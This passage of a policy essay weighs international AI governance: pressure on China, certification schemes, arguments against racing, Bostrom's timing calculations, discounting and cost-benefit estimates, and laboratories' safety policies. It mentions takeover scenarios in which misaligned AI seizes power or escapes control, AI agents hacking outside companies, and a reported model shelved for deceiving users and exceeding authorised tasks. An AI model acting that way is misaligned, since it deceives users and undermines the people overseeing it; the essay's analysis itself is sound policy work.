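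This premise is awkward for Anthropic because a locked-in American lead would roughly mean permanent second place for China. If Goldstein and Salib are right, a lead can get Beijing to negotiate only if Washington is willing to trade away part of it.

For pressure to work, the Chinese government would have to believe that Washington would cut it off if it refused an agreement and relent once it agreed. Recent trade disputes give it reasons to doubt the threat. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need, and The Wire China reported that this forced Washington to delay a major expansion of its export controls. *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (Just Security, 2026) reports that by the end of that year the Trump administration was holding back new controls, even in response to Chinese cyberespionage, for fear of upsetting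 a trade truce. Chu (2026) reported in *Under cover of trade truce with Trump, China expands economic pressure toolkit* that China used the truce to expand its own means of economic pressure.

Chips are the obvious thing to withhold, but Beijing has shown it can do without some of them. As of May 2026, Chinese firms had not completed purchases that Washington had approved, a delay that AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'* attributes to guidance from Beijing. But the same firms were eager to rent American chips abroad, so access to compute matters to them. The November rule on overseas data centres suggests that Washington will sometimes risk retaliation, which makes a threat more believable than it was a year ago.

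### Certification and exclusion

Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, designed a scheme that would put pressure on every country that regulates AI poorly. It has three parts:

- An international AI organisation sets minimum standards for how governments oversee civilian AI.
- The organisation certifies whole countries, leaving each government to deal with its own firms.
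- Certified countries refuse imports of goods that depend on AI from uncertified ones, and can refuse to sell them chips and other inputs.

A country might have to enforce these trade bans to be certified, so each new member would further restrict trade for countries that stay out. Trager and colleagues borrow from existing bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, also restricts trade with non-members.

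The threat is believable only if the members are large markets. A group that included the United States, Europe and Japan could seriously harm an outsider's AI industry. Without the United States, the members would cut themselves off from the best models and most of the best chips. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which imports depended on AI, because so many firms now use it to write software and design products. A scheme for civilian AI would not cover military projects.

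*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, cites the plan, but no government has set up the organisation it requires. The closest actual policy was an American rule of January 2025 that sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. A country's tier depended more on its relations with Washington than on its safety laws. In May 2025 the US government announced that it would not enforce the new requirements. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) urged the Trump administration to keep some version of the tiers and use chips as leverage.

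A more modest proposal, published in Tech Policy Press, needs no new international body. Websites and cloud companies that distribute AI models in the United States would host a foreign open-weight model only if it had passed American safety certification. China might then adopt a similar system or rely on the American one. This would put pressure on Chinese developers who want American users, but not on those developing models they don't release.

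### The case against racing

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a state harms itself by racing, even on assumptions that favour the race. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. A state races towards AGI when it tries to slow its rivals and avoids slowing itself down. Export controls are an attempt to slow rivals, although Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it sees no finish line after which one side has won for good.

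Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first grant that AGI may come soon, that it would let its owner dominate the world, that it matters greatly who that owner is, and that others are racing too. They then list five ways in which racing could still end in catastrophe:

- AI with the wrong goals seizes power.
- Whoever controls obedient AI uses it for tyranny.
- A rival starts a preventive war.
- Rapid disruption wears down institutions until they collapse.
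- People gradually hand over so much to AI that they lose control.

These dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. Even if each of the five had only a 5 per cent chance of happening, independent of the others, the chance of at least one happening would be 23 per cent.

They accept that racing may make sense for a state that is certain its rival will race regardless. But they think such certainty is implausible, because a state's own behaviour affects its rival's choice. A state that speeds up gives its rival a reason to do the same.

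The argument also creates a dilemma for the strategy of keeping a lead. If AGI would not bring lasting dominance, there is less reason to accept extra danger to avoid coming second. If it would, China has a strong reason to sabotage or attack the United States before the lead becomes permanent. Anthropic could answer that even a temporary lead matters, for example because the first country with a powerful hacking model can use it before others have defences. That is a good reason to want a lead, but a weaker reason to run a serious risk of catastrophe to keep it.

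Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation but allow that "carefully crafted deterrence measures" might help. Their argument is therefore weaker against MAIM, which is meant to stop a race, than against a plan to win one.

### How pressure affects the rival's horizon

Threats can also make the other side less patient. Suppose Chinese leaders think that each year brings a 20 per cent chance that the United States will shut them out of advanced AI for good. A benefit that they can enjoy only if they are still in contention five years from now is then worth:

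> 0.8^5 = 33 per cent of its full value

Uncertainty about the future can have the same effect as discounting it at 25 per cent a year, even if leaders are not impatient themselves. Pressure that makes the future look uncertain could therefore create the short-termism that an agreement has to overcome.

Bauschard similarly argues that China could see a large American lead as "a closing window". Beijing's public reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay called for a slowdown and also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Public statements are weak evidence of what a government would accept in private, but combining the two requests gave Beijing an easy reason to dismiss the slowdown.

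It matters whether the pressure would stop if the rival held back. Sabotage under MAIM targets a particular kind of project, so a government can avoid it by not starting one. Throttling is meant to get a deal, and a country can escape trade exclusion by earning a certificate. Anthropic's controls are different because its paper names nothing that China could do to have them lifted. They are therefore the most likely of the four to persuade Chinese leaders that time is against them.

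*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether a leading country could reduce that fear by promising to respect others' sovereignty. The country could, for example, write the promise into the rules that govern how its AI systems behave. But training doesn't always make a system follow its rules, and other countries would need some way to check that it does. Promises by the United States about how it would use AI might also help adversaries coerce it.

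### Pressure and treaties

Hendrycks and colleagues call treaties without force behind them "toothless", but they still want some form of agreement. Basic deterrence needs no treaty because governments can already spy on and sabotage each other. The more stable version includes inspections and an agreed way to stop violations. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to accept these because the alternative is an all-out race under constant threat of attack. MIRI starts with a treaty rather than deterrence but reaches a similar position, since its draft permits strikes on data centres as a last resort.

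Goldstein and Salib want to use pressure to produce an agreement, and Trager and colleagues would use it to keep countries in one and bring others in. Anthropic comes closest to treating pressure as a substitute for an agreement. It supports talks with Chinese experts and hopes that a lead will give the United States leverage over China on AI governance, but it proposes no treaty, and American restraint would last only as long as the lead did.

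Whether pressure helps secure an agreement also depends on which game the two governments are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, a credible penalty can make restraint worthwhile. In an assurance game, preparing for sabotage would give each side a new reason to distrust the other, and inspections would help more than threats.

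## The view that binding restraint is unworkable or unwise

Some sceptics think that neither inspections nor threats will get the United States and China to sign a binding agreement on frontier AI any time soon. Others think that signing one would be a mistake. The two claims need separate evidence, because whether a treaty is achievable does not determine whether it is desirable.

### Why the main parties would refuse

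In June 2026, Chatham House, a research institute in London, argued that a treaty is unworkable. It supports international governance of AI but describes binding coordination on many aspects of AI as "close to impossible" under present conditions.

Chatham House sees no reason for the United States to accept limits by treaty, because it hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them by domestic law whenever it chooses. For now, the United States prefers to shield them from regulation altogether. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. The companies resist disclosure and limits because competition rewards secrecy and speed, and governments are poorly equipped to overrule them. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, less than the major laboratories spend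 in a week.

Nobody else seems likely to break the deadlock. Middle powers worry about losing access to the best AI, and the United Nations works by consensus, which tends to reduce agreements to what the least willing member will accept. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is.

The argument about the United States is the weakest of these. American law can restrain Anthropic but not a laboratory in China, so a US government that feared Chinese superintelligence could gain from a treaty that restrained both. The companies' resistance may not be permanent either, because the heads of five large AI firms have backed pacing in principle since June.

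China's objection is more serious, but it applies only to inspections that would expose its secrets. Plan A's inspectors would mainly check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. If devices can confirm this without revealing the models' weights, China could accept the checks. If not, Chatham House is probably right that Beijing would refuse them.

### Waiting for a crisis

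Chatham House expects serious progress only when doing nothing has become worse than coordinating. The Chernobyl disaster led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the 2008 financial crisis led to stronger capital requirements for banks. Experts had understood both dangers for years beforehand. A crisis forces governments to decide quickly and weakens the people who would otherwise block a deal.

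A shock doesn't reliably produce good rules, though. Chatham House therefore advises governments, companies and institutions to prepare before one happens, so they don't have to improvise a system or accept one that others design. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" similarly called for tools before anyone had agreed to use them.

MIRI would answer that almost everyone survived Chernobyl and could write better rules afterward, but people might not survive a superintelligence that escaped control. Smaller accidents may change too little. AI agents were hacking outside companies by July 2026, and by the end of September the United States and China had agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents but not on any limits. Waiting makes sense only if a disaster comes that is large enough to persuade both governments to act, small enough to survive, and early enough to leave time for a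 treaty.

### What delay costs people alive now

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned of the technology's dangers, has since argued against long delays. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

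Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year, and someone who kept that chance for life could expect to live another 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if:

> (1 − risk that everyone dies) × 1,400 > 40

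This is true at any risk below about 97 per cent.

The result depends mostly on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the same calculation would allow a risk of 33 per cent. The calculation also ignores how the years are distributed. A treatment that immediately killed 97 of every 100 people and gave the other three 1,400 years each would pass the test, with an average of 42 years, but hardly anyone would approve it.

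But few supporters of an agreement want to give up superintelligence forever. Even MIRI expects people to build it eventually, so it is more useful to ask how long to wait.

### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. Bostrom's main models assume that 2.5 per cent of people (one in 40) die each year before the launch. Suppose, for illustration, that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The table shows a person's chance of living to benefit:

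| Risk if launched today | Launch now | Launch in a year |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 50% | 54% |
| **20%** | 80% | 80% |
| **10%** | 90% | 89% |

In the first row, a year's work cuts the risk from 50 to 45 per cent, and 97.5 per cent of people survive the wait, so the chance of surviving both the wait and the remaining risk is 0.975 × 0.55 = 54 per cent. On these assumptions, people should wait until the risk falls to about 20 per cent, which would take nine years if it started at 50 per cent.

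Bostrom similarly finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the danger soon passes, and very slow progress does too because waiting achieves little.

A high discount rate can weaken or strengthen the case for restraint, depending on the model. In the formula for the value of holding back, a high rate makes restraint look worthless because the disaster is far off. In Bostrom's basic model, a higher rate favours waiting, because the danger of launching superintelligence is immediate while most of the extra centuries of life are far off. A higher rate favours haste again only if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. Haste alone therefore does not prove short-termism, since a leader in a hurry may be giving the distant future a great deal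 of weight.

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the system they intend to launch. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is an objection to MIRI's halt, which would stop development well before that point, but much less of one to Plan A, which would pause development when AI matches top human experts. A firm in a close race could hardly stop for a year on its own, so even Bostrom's short pause might need an agreement. He warns, though, that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

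His death rate of 2.5 per cent a year makes short delays look worse than they are. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8 per cent of the world's 8 billion people die each year. At that rate, waiting a year is slightly better than not waiting, even when the risk is 10 per cent. The difference matters less for long delays, because the people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged.

A long halt is harder to justify in these terms. Suppose it lasted 20 years and reduced the risk to 10 per cent. At Bostrom's death rate, a person alive today would have about a 54 per cent chance of living to benefit, so the halt would be better than an immediate launch only if today's risk were above 46 per cent. MIRI quotes one estimate from Geoffrey Hinton below that threshold, a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and another above it, an existential threat of "more than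 50%". MIRI's researchers expect extinction if developers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. If they are right, even people who care only about their own lifespans should want a long halt, provided the research succeeds.

### Whose lives count

All of these calculations leave out people not yet born. Extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, while a delay of some decades would use up only a small part of humanity's possible future. Bostrom showed in 2003 that when future people count too, even a very long delay can be best if it lowers the risk of extinction. In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that anyone who wants the best timeline overall must consider important factors the paper omits.

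People alive today also disagree among themselves. The old and the sick have more to gain from speed, while the young can better afford to wait. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. The response was that concern for one's children does favour a later launch, but concern for one's parents favours an earlier one. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances, although at 58 he has more to gain from haste than most people. People could agree on the evidence about AI and still disagree about how much future people matter.

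Estimates of the economic cost of waiting differ enormously. Chatham House cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise productivity by only about 0.5 per cent over ten years, whereas output in Plan A's scenario grows by 50 per cent in one year. If Acemoglu is right, a year's delay would cost very little. If Plan A is closer, a delay would cost a great deal, but AI that powerful would also be more dangerous. Scher and colleagues would keep today's AI available during a halt, which would preserve the gain Acemoglu expects but lose most of the gain in Plan A's scenario.

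### Rules that protect the leading firms

Another objection is that limits on AI would protect the companies already ahead. In an interview (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz calls open models critical for security, innovation and competition, and discusses what would happen if a handful of laboratories came to dominate AI. His firm invests in start-ups that would benefit from cheap open models.

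The writer Cory Doctorow, who posts as mostlysignssomeportents (2026), shares the concern about corporate power but doubts the danger that the rules are meant to prevent. He doesn't think AI is intelligent or that current techniques will make it so, and he calls worrying about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". On this view, a treaty against superintelligence would do nothing about the real problem, which is corporations with too much power.

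The commercial motive is plausible. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies selling closed models stand to gain from scrutiny of open ones. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) thinks that the call for pacing may be sincere but would also give the leading laboratories time to catch up with the consequences of their own progress. Joe Lonsdale told a conference that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour risk creating an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). His warning is more credible because he is an investor in Anthropic and would presumably profit from that oligopoly.

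Rules can protect large firms just by costing every firm the same amount. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column that its author says Anthropic's Claude mostly wrote, describes audits as fixed costs that a large company can absorb and a start-up can't. A $10 million audit would take 0.1 per cent of annual revenue at a firm earning $10 billion, but half at one earning $20 million.

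Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules could include thresholds that exempt start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture*. This would help small firms that stay small, but a start-up that wanted to challenge Anthropic would eventually cross the threshold. By then, though, the audit might be a minor expense. OpenAI's chief executive has projected that a single training run for a future frontier model could require $100 billion of capital. If so, computing costs would keep out far more competitors than compliance costs would.

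The objection applies to some agreements more than others. MIRI's draft would let companies keep selling their existing frontier models but forbid newcomers to train equally large ones, which is close to giving the present leaders a permanent licence. Plan A would make firms publish nearly all their research, so others could catch up. Doctorow's doubt about AI's intelligence applies to every agreement, but AI agents have already broken into companies' systems, and they could do more damage whether or not anyone calls them intelligent.

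### Slowing down without a treaty

By 13 September, the day after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, David Sacks had replied that the leading companies could simply slow down if they are so worried. Sacks was the White House's adviser on AI until March and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his core argument that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they could most easily prevent superintelligence by agreeing not to create it.

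Sacks told the companies to go ahead but to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or for an approval process that would supersede product liability. He thinks liability and market pressure already discipline them. The European Union will start holding makers of standalone software liable for harm from defects on 9 December 2026, even if they were not careless. Sacks also questions the independence of METR, the kind of outside evaluator Amodei wants inside the laboratories, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

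Sacks is right that a company can slow down on its own without permission, as Anthropic did in November when it delayed training its next model. But he told two competitors to "agree" while refusing them the legal protection an agreement might require. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter laboratories even from clearly beneficial cooperation.

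His advice also conflicts with his argument in August that a federal AI regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China" (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). If the two leading American companies slowed down voluntarily, they would create the same handicap.

Commercial pressure makes a long voluntary pause unlikely. Karpf writes that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money" and notes that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Liability gives a firm some reason to be careful, but no reason to worry about damage beyond what it could pay.

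How much a voluntary slowdown would achieve depends on how far behind the next developers are. If they needed five years to catch up, Anthropic and OpenAI could remove much of the near-term danger without a treaty. But Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and a lead that short would leave very little time for a slowdown.

### A body with power over everyone's AI

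A body enforcing a worldwide limit would need to know where AI chips were and how they were being used, and be able to shut them down. Whoever controlled it could use the same powers to cripple another country's economy or favour their own companies. Sacks has said that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, similarly argues that giving everyone access to "personal superintelligence" would guard against control by a few companies and governments.

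The danger is greater if the body is allowed to build what it forbids others to build. Scher and colleagues suggest that a halt could end with a single, globally monitored project to create superintelligence. If that project succeeded, the people running it would have the most powerful technology in the world and no competitor.

Supporters can design an agreement to prevent some abuses of power. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China must both approve the Council's decisions, so neither could easily turn it against the other, although together they could still turn it against other countries. The vetoes also weaken enforcement, and any other safeguard against abuse is likely to do the same. Plan A avoids a world regulator by having each government control its own companies while other governments watch.

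In *AI 140 Trying to Hold the Line*, Mowshowitz responds to the fear that a ban would cause social changes nobody knows how to control. He finds this a strange reason to build superintelligence instead, since nobody knows how to do that safely either.

Much depends on how widely power would spread without an agreement. If a frontier model comes to cost $100 billion to train, only a few companies and governments will have one, and power will be concentrated with or without an agreement, though in different ways. Zuckerberg's safeguard would work better if open models stayed close to the frontier and helped defenders at least as much as attackers.

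The fear of an overpowerful body is hard to reconcile with Chatham House's view that international institutions are too weak to enforce anything, unless the two apply at different times. Governments might fail to agree on a carefully limited body now, then hastily create a much more powerful one after a disaster, when few people would be able to object.

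## Whether decision makers discount time or costs that fall on others

Critics often say that governments and AI firms neglect catastrophic risks because they discount the long term. The formula for the value of holding back can test this explanation, because it shows how much each possible cause could contribute.

### The formula with numbers

Suppose an AI disaster five years from now would cost the world $100 trillion, and restraint by every developer would lower its probability by 10 percentage points. A decision maker who bore the whole loss and did not discount it would value that restraint at $10 trillion. The table shows how this value changes when one assumption is altered at a time, and then when three of the changes are combined.

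| Assumption | Weight that remains | Value of holding back |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | 100% | $10 trillion |
| **Discount rate of 5% a year** | 78% | $7.8 trillion |
| **Discount rate of 15% a year** | 50% | $5 trillion |
| **Rivals carry on, so restraint removes a tenth as much risk** | 10% | $1 trillion |
| **Decision maker bears 1% of the loss** | 1% | $100 billion |
| **Rivals carry on, 1% share, 5% discount rate** | 0.08% | $7.8 billion |

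A 1 per cent share is realistic for a company worth $1 trillion, since that is the most its owners can lose.

Discount rates would have to be extreme to matter as much as rivals carrying on or losses falling on others. For a disaster five years away, a rate of about 58 per cent a year has the same effect as rivals carrying on, and a rate of about 150 per cent has the same effect as bearing only 1 per cent of the loss. At an ordinary rate of 5 per cent, the disaster would have to be 94 years away for discounting to match the effect of bearing only 1 per cent of the loss.

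The causes also differ in how much correcting them would change a firm's decision. Suppose the firm in the last row would have to give up $50 billion to hold back. Making it perfectly patient would raise the value of holding back from $7.8 billion to $10 billion, so it would still race. An agreement that bound all its rivals would raise the value to $78 billion, enough for the firm to hold back. The agreement might also reduce the $50 billion cost, since customers would have no faster competitor to turn to. Liability for the whole loss would raise the value to $780 billion, if the firm could somehow pay.

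Doubt that restraint would reduce the risk can matter as much as discounting. A firm that thinks universal restraint would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points instead of 10 will value that restraint a hundredth as much.

### Leaders who stop counting when they leave office

Time matters far more to a leader who ignores everything that happens after leaving office. Such a president, with two years left, would give full weight to a disaster next year but none to one five years away. The president would see no benefit in preventing the later disaster, even if a treaty bound every rival, and would sign only for benefits that arrived before leaving office, such as public credit.

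Few leaders can be that indifferent, because a disaster that killed everyone would kill them even after they left office. The cutoff therefore explains neglect of survivable disasters, such as a long failure of the power grid, better than neglect of extinction. Likewise, a company's owners can leave outsiders to pay for a ruined power grid, but extinction would kill its executives too. If executives who fear extinction still race, it is more likely because they expect their rivals to build the same thing anyway.

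### How near decision makers think the danger is

The argument that discounting is not the main cause depends on the danger being close, and people in the field disagree about that. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Digg reported in November that fellow co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of a "minimal" version before 2028 at 65 per cent.

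The Forecasting Research Institute found much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked experts and superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, when AI would outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster chose 2047.

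These dates imply very different weights for the same loss:

| When the loss occurs | Weight at 5% a year | Weight at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| **In 2 years** | 91% | 76% |
| **In 5 years** | 78% | 50% |
| **In 24 years (2050)** | 31% | 3% |

Even at a 15 per cent discount rate, a loss two years away keeps most of its weight, but a loss in 2050 is cut about 29-fold, a larger reduction than the one from rivals carrying on in the earlier example. Short-termism therefore explains the behaviour of politicians who accept the later dates better than that of laboratory heads, who expect powerful AI soon, and for whom it is a poor explanation. New evidence that the danger was close might change those politicians' minds even if they became no more patient.

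The comparison is rough because the forecasts concern different milestones, and a disaster could come before or well after any of them. The institute also collected its answers in April and May, before AI agents began breaking into outside companies. Forecasters have been too cautious before. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, notes that on two of four benchmarks, AI performance in June 2022 fell outside the 90 per cent confidence range that forecasters had given ten months earlier.

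### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends

US agencies decide how much to spend on saving lives by estimating what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, and they discount benefits that come later. Shulman and Thornley apply this method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people.

The paper's main risk estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of catastrophe over the next century at 10 per cent from AI and 3 per cent from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 per cent. If these risks are independent and steady over time, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, which is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

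Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes vaccine research, better protective equipment, monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They judge that it would reduce the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range. They also assume that the government pays all the costs immediately and gets the benefits only after ten years, discounted at 7 per cent a year:

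> 181,500 × $7 million / 1.07^10 = $646 billion

The package is worth buying even at this high discount rate. About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the result doesn't depend on concern for foreigners or future generations. With the figures Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable (a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

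The reduction in risk is the least certain input. To defend their estimate, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This is plausible, but nobody can check it. Under their other cautious assumptions, the package's benefits would still equal its costs if the reduction were only 0.062 percentage points.

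AI safety and governance would receive at most $10 billion of the money, so the calculation is mostly about other dangers. It supports more funding for AI safety research but offers little guidance on whether to slow AI down, which could cost much more.

Shulman and Thornley also show where an agreement could help. Suppose another measure would reduce the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points but cost $1 trillion. At a 7 per cent discount rate, the United States should not pay for it alone, because its own benefit would be $646 billion, but countries that shared the cost could all gain. At 2 per cent, a rate the US Environmental Protection Agency uses, the American benefit would be about $1.04 trillion, just enough to justify acting alone. In a close case like this, the discount rate can determine whether a country needs partners.

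Like Bostrom's calculations, this approach gives no weight to the generations that extinction would prevent. Shulman and Thornley reply that a policy based on those generations' interests would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and that no democracy could maintain it. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as such a policy would. Even if they are wrong about that, governments could do much more than they do now without caring about distant generations.

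### An estimate for AI alone

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones asks the same kind of question about AI. He starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous.

The answer might be large because US agencies value a life at around $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death worth about $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000.

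In the full model, Jones also accounts for how well the spending works. The main case assumes a one-time extinction risk of 1 per cent, ten years away, of which spending could remove at most half. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones discounts at about 1 per cent a year and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

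Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Case | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| **Main case** | 15.8% |
| **Danger 5 years away** | 16.9% |
| **Danger 20 years away** | 10.2% |
| **Extinction risk of 0.5%** | 8.3% |
| **Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk** | 5.9% |
| **One future generation also counts** | 29.5% |

Moving the danger from five to twenty years away reduces yearly spending by about 40 per cent, partly because there are more years to spend in, but total spending over the period rises.

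Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of them. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

Under Jones's rough test, spending nothing is best when the effectiveness of the spending, multiplied by what people would pay to remove the avoidable risk, is below 1. In the main case, the product is 3. It would fall to 0.3 if the extinction risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Raising the discount rate to 7 per cent, without changing the value of a life, would lower it only to about 1.7. On this test, a government that spends nothing is more likely to doubt the danger, or to doubt that money can reduce it, than to be impatient.

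The estimate is weakest on effectiveness, because nobody has measured how much risk another $100 billion of safety research would remove. Jones also treats the country as a single person who bears the whole loss and faces no rivals. The model can therefore show what a society should want, but not what competing firms will do. Jones acknowledges this, writing that the actions of AI laboratories have "huge externalities", and suggests that governments might tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

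*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. That is at least ten times the risk in Jones's main case, so doubt about the danger can't explain Amodei's conduct.

### Long bets on profit

The firms' spending makes it hard to believe that they are impatient in general. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Much of that is for AI data centres, which may take years to pay off. The total is nearly twice what Shulman and Thornley's whole package would cost over ten years.

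Anthropic is making a similar bet. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, while *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives $750 billion. Either figure is about six times the $131 billion Anthropic has on hand.

This shows that investors will wait for profits they expect to be large, but it doesn't show that the same firms are patient about safety. As Stein's model implies, a firm may build data centres that investors can see while cutting safety work that they can't. The spending may also reflect competition, since a firm that waits could lose chips and customers to a rival.

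These commitments also make it more expensive to slow down later. Mills reports that some of Anthropic's agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. A firm that slowed down could therefore lose revenue while still paying for computers it was not using.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's safety policy gives more direct evidence about competition. According to techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause development, regardless of what anyone else did, if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe.

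Anthropic later added an exception that lets it lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous level of capability without those safeguards (Mengesha, 2026, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*).

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in February no longer contains the original promise. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and has an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic now publishes risk reports, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether its precautions are adequate. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that if a report relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other developers' systems already pose, both the company's board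 and an independent trust must approve it.

OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

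These exceptions follow the logic of the formula. If every company reasons that its rivals will create the danger anyway, safeguards can weaken across the industry while each company believes it has added almost nothing to the risk. Companies would still have this reason for the exceptions if they were more patient, but an agreement that held all of them to the same safeguards would remove it.

But a company that wanted to keep making money would also find this wording useful. It would judge for itself whether a rival's system was dangerous, and it would have a strong interest in the answer. techtrenches.dev takes the more cynical view, pointing out that Anthropic raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI and filed to go public before warning that AI might be becoming too dangerous to keep building. That order of events fits a profit motive, but it also fits a company that became more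 worried as its models improved.

Mengesha applies the public-good argument to accident preparation and adds that firms avoid precise promises because vague ones leave them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Even very patient firms would have both problems.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

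The decision shows that a firm in a close race will sometimes give up an immediate gain for safety, even when no treaty or law requires it. This is evidence against the idea that the leading firms care only about the next quarter. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would protect outsiders at its own expense, because customers don't want a deceptive assistant either, and another incident like July's could have brought lawsuits and regulation.

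The sacrifice was also fairly small, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, only about a month after the cancelled date. Cancelling a release also does not stop a company from training a successor or using the model in its own research. A long delay while a rival was gaining a lead would be a better test of restraint.

### What Anthropic tells investors

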